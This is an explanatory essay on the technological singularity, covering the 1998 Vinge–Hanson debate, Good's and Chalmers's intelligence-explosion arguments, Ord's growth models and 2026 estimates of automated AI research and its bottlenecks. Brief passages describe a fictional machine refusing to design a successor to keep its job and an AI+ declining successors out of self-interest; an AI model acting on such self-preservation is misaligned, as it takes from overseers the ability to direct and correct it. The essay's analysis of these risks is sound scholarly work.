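In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and the argument then moved for two weeks to the Extropians email list, where many early transhumanists gathered. Vinge noticed that these critics most often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

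The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, then nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, because they can't tell which actions would help. This counts against Vinge in particular, because he asks in his own essay whether people can guide events so as to survive. He compares them to someone starting an avalanche, who may not know which push is right but can choose where to push, and that choice makes sense only if some predictions are better than others.

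Hanson disputed the comparison with goldfish, arguing that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly, whereas humans can and already know a lot about minds in general. Vinge summarised the point as saying that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly, and admitted that he had no "killer argument" against it.

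Vinge could still be right about prediction, though, if people can understand only "slowly." A weather model that takes two days to calculate tomorrow's weather may be a good theory of the atmosphere, but it is useless as a forecast. If people needed fifty years to understand an invention that a superhuman mind made in an afternoon, Hanson would be right that they could understand it, but they still could not predict what came next.

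Others have tried to predict what superhuman minds would do without understanding how they think. Hanson argued from selection that if minds can copy themselves, those that put more of their resources into copying will eventually be the majority. Doctors can use similar reasoning to predict that overusing an antibiotic will produce resistant bacteria. Bostrom argued that if there are many independent competitors, some of their behavior should be predictable from economic rationality. For example, they would presumably trade when both sides gained and bid up the price of anything scarce.

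Both arguments depend on there being several competing minds, and Bostrom suspected there might be only one. A single dominant mind has no rivals to trade with and faces no selection from competition, so a forecaster would have to know its goal, as the club player knows the opponent's goal in chess. The physicist Michael Nielsen's argument also applies to a single mind. However clever a mind is, it probably can't send signals faster than light, and there are computing problems it can't solve efficiently. Vinge accepted that some clear goals would remain out of reach.

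As the argument continued on the email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney compared people predicting posthumans to insects predicting people. Insects don't understand human society, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that predicts people fairly well at that level of detail. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time. Finney concluded that people might similarly predict some simple things about posthumans, and he thought Hanson's reasoning from selection could be an example.

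This success is modest and can end abruptly. A cockroach's instincts, for example, did not prepare it for insecticide. We might predict from selection and economics that superhuman minds would compete for energy and land, but not whether they would leave enough of either for us, which is probably what most people would want to know.

By the end of the discussion, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Early on, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that the word "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. Vinge distinguished a mild version of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than past progress, from a strong one, that superhumans would be beyond our understanding. He found the mild version very credible. He still leaned towards the strong one intuitively, but said that a more level-headed view had come to seem more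 plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

In that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with an enormous amount of unconscious processing underneath. Such a mind would seem like a human with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". People could perhaps understand its decisions but have no way to check the hunches behind them.

Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did, and that Vinge wouldn't defend his opinions about how soon or how fast this would happen. The complaint is fair, but even the mild claim has some substance, because it would be false if superhuman minds merely did more of the engineering that people already do.

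### A horizon depends on who is looking

When Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel at a 1982 AI conference, the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything except the name, Vinge told Orban. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and perfectly intelligible to anyone taking part, and that he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge conceded in the same interview that the event horizon might be a "moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

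Michael Lorrey, another participant in the 1998 discussion, went further. He argued that a singularity is the horizon of a particular person's view of the future. In his view, people become more intelligent and see further ahead as they approach the point that once looked incomprehensible, so nobody ever reaches the singularity.

Suppose a person can make useful predictions across an amount of change *F*, and the world changes at a rate *r*. Her prediction horizon is then roughly *F*/*r* years. If *F* is the amount of change that now happens in twenty years, her horizon shrinks to ten years when the pace of change doubles, and to five when it doubles again. But if enhancement doubles *F* every time the pace doubles, her horizon stays at twenty years, while an unenhanced person's falls to five after two doublings.

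Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. He expected the change to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, which is more than "horizon" suggests. He also doubted that the enhanced being would still be the same person. A child develops from an embryo by continuous growth, yet it seems odd to say that the embryo was merely moving towards its horizon. If enhancement changes someone that much, it isn't obvious that the original person still exists to keep up with progress.

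Enhancing people until they match the other minds around them is more likely to restore understanding than the ability to predict outcomes. Two evenly matched grandmasters understand each other's moves very well, but the Elo formula gives each an expected score of one half, so neither can say who will win. If a club player became a grandmaster, she would follow a game against another grandmaster much better than before, but she could no longer be sure of the result.

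Marcus Hutter's paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes between viewing the singularity from outside and from inside, and between an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence. An increase in speed, for example, looks different from each perspective. If computers ran a society of emulated people and their simulated surroundings a thousand times faster than real life, outside observers would see a century of that society's history pass in about five weeks. The people inside would notice no change in their own world, because their clocks would run as fast as their thoughts, but a day in the outside world would seem to them to last nearly three years.

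If each generation in that society were much more intelligent than its parents, the parents would find the world harder and harder to follow, even though they are insiders too and run at the same speed as their children. Being an insider therefore protects people from a pure speed explosion, but in an intelligence explosion only those who keep improving have a chance of keeping up.

### What enhancement would bring about or prevent

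If a singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human minds, then strong cognitive enhancement counts as one. A surgeon who raised one patient's intelligence far above that of anyone who has ever lived would have caused a singularity, even if the patient then behaved exactly as her family predicted. So a society can't avoid a singularity by enhancing its members to keep up with machines, although it could still avoid one if its enhancements stopped short of greater-than-human intelligence.

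If a singularity is the failure of prediction, enhancement may delay that failure for the people who are enhanced, or prevent it, provided that it works quickly enough. Vinge expected the humans of the time to benefit from enhancement if the transition took years. He also thought a "hard take-off", in which the transition takes about a hundred hours, was more plausible than most of his friends did. Enhancement would be too slow to help anyone in that case.

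The same enhancement policy could reduce how far ahead unenhanced people can predict, because their enhanced neighbours would make the world change faster. Vinge imagined one segment of society absorbing immense changes and diverging from the rest, which he found unsettling but not necessarily disastrous. A singularity could then have happened for some people in a city but not for others. A government that wanted to avoid a singularity for everyone would have to offer the enhancement to everyone and decide what to do about those who refused it.

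Someone in 2026 who can't foresee the world of 2080 gets no help with a forecast from the possibility that an enhanced version of herself might find that world quite ordinary. Enhancement could spare her from watching her models fail, but she still wouldn't know in advance whether she would like the result.

### Musk, Altman and the point of no return

Two leaders of AI companies have recently used the phrase "event horizon" in a different sense. In February 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, declared, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman (2026), a mathematician, quotes both in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and takes the phrase to mean a point of no return, at which a system becomes able to improve itself without human help. Klainerman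 doubts that AI has come close to this point.

Nobody outside a black hole's horizon can see past it, and nothing that crosses it can come back. In human affairs, one of these properties can easily occur without the other. A diver who has just left the board can't return to it, but everyone at the pool can predict where she will land. Someone walking into thick fog can't see what is ahead but can turn round at any time.

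If Altman is right, a singularity can no longer be prevented, however well people can foresee what it will be like. Life in June 2025 felt fairly normal, but that is not evidence for or against his claim. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon, and life also feels normal to people far from any black hole.

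## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good gave the best-known argument that a machine slightly more intelligent than any person would soon lead to much more intelligent ones, because it could work on its own successor. People would avoid this kind of singularity if that process never started, or if it stalled early.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument takes up only a few lines and has five steps:

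1. Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. At least one of these would be better than the machine itself.
5. That successor can do the same, and so can its successors, so intelligence explodes and leaves human beings far behind.

The third step follows from the definition. The fourth doesn't quite follow, since a machine might be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If humans designed and built the machine, it is something human designers can build. A better designer can build something better than the best of what humans can build, so the machine can build something better than itself.

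A bigger problem is that Good's argument starts from a machine that far surpasses everybody at everything. Such a machine is already a superintelligence, so the argument is of little help to someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist. Good did give a reason to expect one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, though he offered no calculation to support this.

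Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not looking for ways to avoid an explosion. But he called the machine the last invention people need ever make only "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

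### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers starts lower down. He writes AI+ for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, by any margin, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he sets at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument then has three premises, and he qualifies each of them with the words "absent defeaters":

1. People will build human-level AI before long.
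2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.

It follows that superintelligence will arrive before too long, unless there is a defeater. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which Chalmers considers conservative. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He does not define it as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make his conclusion nearly empty.

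He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaves like a brain would be a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on whether engineers can keep improving the method that produces human-level AI, as they can with most software.

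The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports it with what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough to exceed a hundred times human intelligence, the level Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence. The thesis only has to hold for those 49 steps.

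If returns diminish, though, intelligence can level off. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series is better than its designer, and there is no last generation, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Good's argument establishes at most that there will always be a next improvement, which is also true here.

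Chalmers thinks a 10% gain in ability is more likely to lead to gains of more than 10%. He notes that Alan Turing was not enormously more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison gives his view some support, but it shows only that small differences in ability can matter a great deal when a field is new. Later problems may be harder, as they were for chip makers, who needed many times more researchers to keep up the same pace of improvement. Critics such as Thorstad reject the singularity hypothesis. Measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research are directly relevant to Chalmers's premise.

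Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion to answer the objection that intelligence is not a single thing. His version requires only a capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and something people care about. The strength of the link varies, and he finds an explosion in the capacity to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy.

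### What could stop it

Chalmers divides the possible obstacles into kinds, and they differ in how far they depend on what people decide.

| Obstacle | Examples | Fact about the world or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Human intelligence is already near the upper limit; people can't create anything more intelligent than themselves; returns diminish | Fact |
| Correlation | Systems get ever better at programming but not at science or warfare | Mostly fact |
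| Situational defeater | Nuclear war; a nanotechnological accident; a shortage of energy or money | Partly fact, partly the unintended result of choices |
| Motivational defeater | People don't want to build AI+, or governments forbid it; AI+ systems decline to build successors | Choice, by people at first and perhaps later by machines |

If returns diminish fast enough, an intelligence explosion won't happen even if nobody tries to prevent it, and both AI and human enhancement can continue. A nuclear war might also prevent an explosion, but it would stop AI progress too, so it wouldn't count as avoiding one in any useful sense. Deliberately avoiding an explosion requires motivational defeaters. For example, a law could forbid AI+ but allow work on medical AI. AI progress would then continue, provided that "pursuing AI" doesn't have to mean pursuing every kind of AI.

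Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he says it is far from obvious that there will be any. They become harder to classify once the first AI+ exists. Its makers might design it not to want successors, in which case their choice would still prevent the explosion. But it might instead conclude on its own that a successor would be against its interests, and people would then have avoided an explosion by luck. A single AI+ that greatly valued building better ones could be enough to start the explosion if it came first, but Chalmers thinks other AI+ systems might be able to control it if it came later.

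### The growth equation

Chalmers's argument leaves the speed of the explosion open. To study it, economists and AI researchers usually write down an equation in which the rate of improvement depends on how capable AI already is:

*dA/dt* = *k* *A*^*r*

Here *A* is a measure of AI capability, *t* is time, and *dA/dt* is the rate at which capability is rising. The constant *k* is positive and sets the pace. The exponent *r* measures how much existing capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^*r*. If *r* is 0, better AI does not speed up AI progress. If *r* is 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if *r* is 2, it improves four times as fast.

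The table shows what happens if *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 per year.

| *r* | Kind of growth | *A* after 2 years | *A* after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower and slower | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0 | The same amount each year | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential | 2.25 | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | 148 |
| 1.1 | Singular, reaching infinity at year 20 | 2.9 | 1,024 |
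| 2 | Singular, reaching infinity at year 2 | – | – |

The percentage growth rate is *k* *A*^(*r*−1). As *A* increases, this rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and rises if *r* is above 1. With *r* at 2, the growth rate doubles whenever capability doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is why infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

It may seem odd that anyone would expect *r* to exceed 1 when ideas get harder to find. Ord explains how it can happen, using a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues. In Jones's equation for technological growth, *λ* describes how much extra researchers add and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research and *A* is their efficiency, meaning how much research they get out of each computer. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling *A* then doubles the number of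 researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

so growth is singular whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. In other words, the extra researchers must add more than the growing difficulty takes away. Ord notes that this is really a labour explosion, because the model's AI researchers get more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

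### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation above, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity by a fixed date. In his August 2026 paper, Ord asked whether this is true in general or only because modellers use a power of *A*. He replaced *kA*^*r* with an arbitrary function *f*(*A*), so that *dA/dt* = *f*(*A*).

The time needed to reach infinity is then fairly easy to work out. When capability is rising at a rate *f*(*A*), a small gain *dA* takes a time of *dA*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ all the way to infinity gives

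time to infinity = ∫ *dA* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral is finite; otherwise *A* stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. Ord also requires *f*(*A*) to stay above zero, since capability would otherwise stop rising at some level. For powers of *A*, the integral is finite exactly when *r* is greater than 1.

The function *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* rises faster than *A*, so growth is faster than exponential, but the integral is still infinite. Starting from about 2.7 and measuring time in years, *A* reaches 10 to the power 10 after 3.1 years, 10 to the power 100 after 5.4 years, and 10 to the power 1,000 after 7.7 years. Each tenfold increase in the number of zeros takes another 2.3 years, so *A* never becomes infinite. This is double exponential growth, which Kurzweil believes he has found in the history of computing. After doing the work, Ord discovered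 that Kurzweil had recommended the same equation in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, partly because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

Such an equation could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of the total, because they learned a little from one another. But only a narrow range of functions produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Squaring the logarithm makes growth singular, and a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would slow it to less than exponential. If intelligence rose continuously, this intermediate kind of growth would be little more than a curiosity.

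### Growth in steps

Intelligence would rise in steps, however, because in Good's argument each machine designs the next, and the design takes time. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before the system can amplify it again, so at a distance of 30 metres the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. These steps are too short to matter much, but a step in AI development can take months or years.

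Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. If it never falls below some positive minimum, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is still finite at that date. With *f*(*A*) = *A*², for instance, continuous growth reaches infinity in a finite time, but growth in steps of equal duration is only double exponential.

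Growth in steps can be singular only if the steps get shorter and shorter. Ord proves that it is singular if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- Capability grows without bound as the number of turns increases. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

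Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't meet the condition because their total grows without limit. The boundlessness condition is much easier to meet, since adding the same small amount each generation is enough.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other, and two of Ord's examples show how strange the results can be. In the first, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If *A* starts at 1, it becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth turn, about two years and one month from the start, it has 620 digits. The growth is still not singular. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is very slightly quicker, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This growth is singular because *A* reaches infinity after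 about 100 years and seven months, though by the end of year 100 it has risen by only about 516.

The first of these is far more worrying for anyone concerned about an intelligence explosion. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens after infinitely many turns, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the first century.

### Doublings of two years, one year and six months

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) published one of the earliest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that this rate of progress would be proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that people would spend a fixed amount each year on artificial computer scientists. These additions would make the cost of computing fall faster, so the same yearly spending would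 buy more of them.

In this model, any spending at all leads to infinity. If a year's spending, at the initial price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community, infinity arrives in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth between 21 and 22. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore delays the singularity by about seventeen years but doesn't prevent it. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years.

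Ord uses a simpler version. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

so computers become infinitely fast at the end of year 4. Moravec found that the improvement needn't even be exponential. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the generation times still add up to a finite total, but if it is only *n* times as fast, they don't.

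Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce new chips however quickly the designers think. The first four doublings are unaffected and end at year 3.75, when computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on there are four doublings a year, so speed grows exponentially, 16-fold every year, but never reaches infinity.

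| Total gain in speed | Always two years per doubling | Halving down to three months | Halving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 16-fold | Year 8 | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 1,024-fold | Year 20 | Year 5.25 | A day and a half before the end of year 4 |
| About a millionfold | Year 40 | Year 7.75 | Two minutes before the end of year 4 |

The three-month floor removes the singularity, but it delays the 1,024-fold gain by only about 15 months. Without the feedback from AI researchers, the same gain would take nearly four times as long.

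In this example each generation doubles the speed, so the generation time and the doubling time are the same, but they can differ. If a new generation arrives once a year, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and then six weeks. There can't be a singularity while each generation takes a year, though someone who tracked only the doubling time might expect one.

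### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and developing a better way to train a large AI model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software through which it uses tools and organises its work, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so repeatedly rewriting it without changing the model would probably soon stop helping.

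If the generation time has a floor, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Before it begins, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI systems take over more of the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth is faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth settles into a new exponential, much steeper than the old one. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The example with the three-month floor covers the middle phases, and its faster-than-exponential growth ends at year 3.75. Ord assumes that each turn of the loop improves capability by a constant factor. If the improvements shrank, the later phases would be slower.

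He lists six places where the ceiling might be:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, would lose some unbalanced games and couldn't predict every chaotic system.
- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and it would take a very long time to reach the others.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
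- **The type of algorithm.** Likewise, the best possible neural network may fall well short of what another method could do with the same computing power.
- **Training data.** In some domains there may not be enough information to learn from, especially where people's knowledge is hard to put into words.
- **Earlier limits.** The first system in the series may have flaws that stop the whole process sooner.

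A ceiling on intelligence would prevent superintelligence only if it were fairly low. The limits of physics give little reason to expect a low ceiling, because there is no particular reason to think that human brains are near them. As Chalmers says, it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper bound. Limits from data, algorithms and the flaws of the first system are more likely to stop an explosion early, but engineers might find a way around them, as they did when one kind of computing hardware replaced another. Chalmers similarly argues that a series of small improvements can get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, but an intelligent designer may notice a better, quite different design and switch to it directly.

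### What is being measured

All of this assumes that intelligence can be measured by a number *A*. Even if everybody agreed on which AI systems are more intelligent than others, they would still have to decide how much more, and the apparent shape of progress depends on that decision. For example, if a chess program gains 400 Elo points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so it is also correct to say that the program is improving exponentially, as measured by those odds.

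Any claim that progress is accelerating or that returns are diminishing depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves much room for dispute.

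Growth is singular if a quantity passes every finite level by a fixed date. When a quantity does this, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the test for a singularity therefore gives the same answer for a wide range of measures.

The exceptions are measures that can become infinite when nothing remarkable has happened. One example is the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes, which is 100 at 99% accuracy, 1,000 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%. A pocket calculator that never gets a sum wrong is already infinite on this measure, but nobody would call it a singularity. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is a little like this. It measures how long the tasks an AI system can complete would take people. If it became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might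 still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

### What the early stages can't show

Ord warns that measuring *r* over the next few years won't settle whether a singularity is on the way, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole path to infinity. Growth can be explosive early on and slow later, or the reverse. In his example, a capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the capability would rise about 310-fold in the first year but remain finite at every date.

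Measurements of AI capability are also too rough to settle whether *r* is above 1. In the table of growth rates above, capability after two years is 2.7 if *r* is 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth, and 2.9 if *r* is 1.1, which gives growth that reaches infinity in year 20. No existing measure could reliably tell these two values apart. Ord still counts a measured *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against it, but he would also want to know how *r* is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

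### Finite but fast

A singularity in the mathematical sense would require infinitely many generations of AI in a finite time, so the intervals between them would become too short for any factory, experiment or computer. It would also require capability to have no upper limit. Chalmers and Ord both expect physics to rule out such a singularity, except on measures that can reach infinity harmlessly, so people will probably avoid it without trying.

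Hardly any advocate of the intelligence explosion relies on infinite growth. Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the process that Good described, whether or not any quantity becomes infinite. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity. Growth that slows and stops at a finite level could easily satisfy both descriptions.

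If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. At two years per generation, that is 98 years. If each generation also thinks twice as fast as the last, so that the generation time halves from two years until it reaches three months, the same gain takes 15 years. The second path is no more singular than the first, but children born when AI reached human level would still be at school when it ended. Faster progress can be dangerous even if the shape of the curve stays the same. Ord points out that if AI merely made AI research ten times as fast, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

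The generation time also depends partly on policy. Ord mentions restrictions such as limits on how much capability can grow each month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. If governments allowed a new generation at most once a year, and everybody complied, the hundredfold gain would come after 50 years instead of 15. This would only delay the gain, unless returns ran out in the meantime or people decided to stop.

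## Whether AI research is already feeding back on itself

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so AI progress already feeds back on itself to some extent. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement would have to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner, despite being harder to find. The best current estimate is that this isn't happening yet, but the estimate is rough, and fairly small changes to its assumptions would reverse it.

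### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but rejects the growth that is supposed to follow. In one model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually ends. A 1960 paper, for example, extrapolated world population growth and arrived at an infinite population in 2026.

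Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's use of Alan Turing to show that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in the ability to design machines. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. A machine might likewise become more intelligent without becoming a better designer. Researchers can avoid this problem by directly measuring how much AI helps with AI research, which nobody could do when Chalmers wrote in 2010.

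### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

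New ideas probably do get harder to find, but an intelligence explosion requires only that research effort grow faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share what they find.

AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many a single company could run. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a time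 limit of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate also assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost the same to run as today's, and such systems don't exist yet.

Whether so many researchers would be enough depends on the returns to research. This is the ratio *λ*/*β* in Jones's growth equation, where *λ* measures the effect of extra researchers and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If research effort doubles, software efficiency eventually doubles *λ*/*β* times. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, the same condition as in Ord's growth equation.

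Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated this ratio from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues report, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a ratio below 1.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress would be after full automation if nothing else limited it. Averaging the three areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling would take 76% as long. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, as it does now. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

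One problem with this calculation is that a *λ* of 1.40 means that twice as many people working at once get more than twice as much done, whereas Jones assumed they would duplicate one another's work. This matters little as long as the ratio is right. With *λ* at 1 and the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

The second, more serious problem is that training a frontier model can take three months or more, while by the ninth doubling, software efficiency is doubling in about two weeks. The last part of the calculation therefore works only if developers can keep improving AI systems without training new ones from scratch. They can do this to some extent by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, but nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

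### Bottlenecks

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If AI sped up nine-tenths of a research project without limit but did not speed up the other tenth, the project would become at most ten times faster.

How much this matters depends on what counts as an intelligence explosion. Thorstad means growth over many orders of magnitude, which a tenfold limit on the speed of research would make much slower. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A tenfold speed-up that lasted a few years would meet their definition despite the bottleneck.

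The most closely studied bottleneck is compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. A million AI systems doing research on the same computers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

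Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in relative prices to estimate how far labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends largely on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI systems might find better ways to do this.

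The returns to research may also look better than they are because compute was growing at the same time. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10 and *A* is 100, capability is 100, and making the algorithms a thousand times better changes nothing until somebody buys more chips. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up anyway. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

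Data could be another bottleneck. Text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can also quickly check much of AI research, but in biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment.

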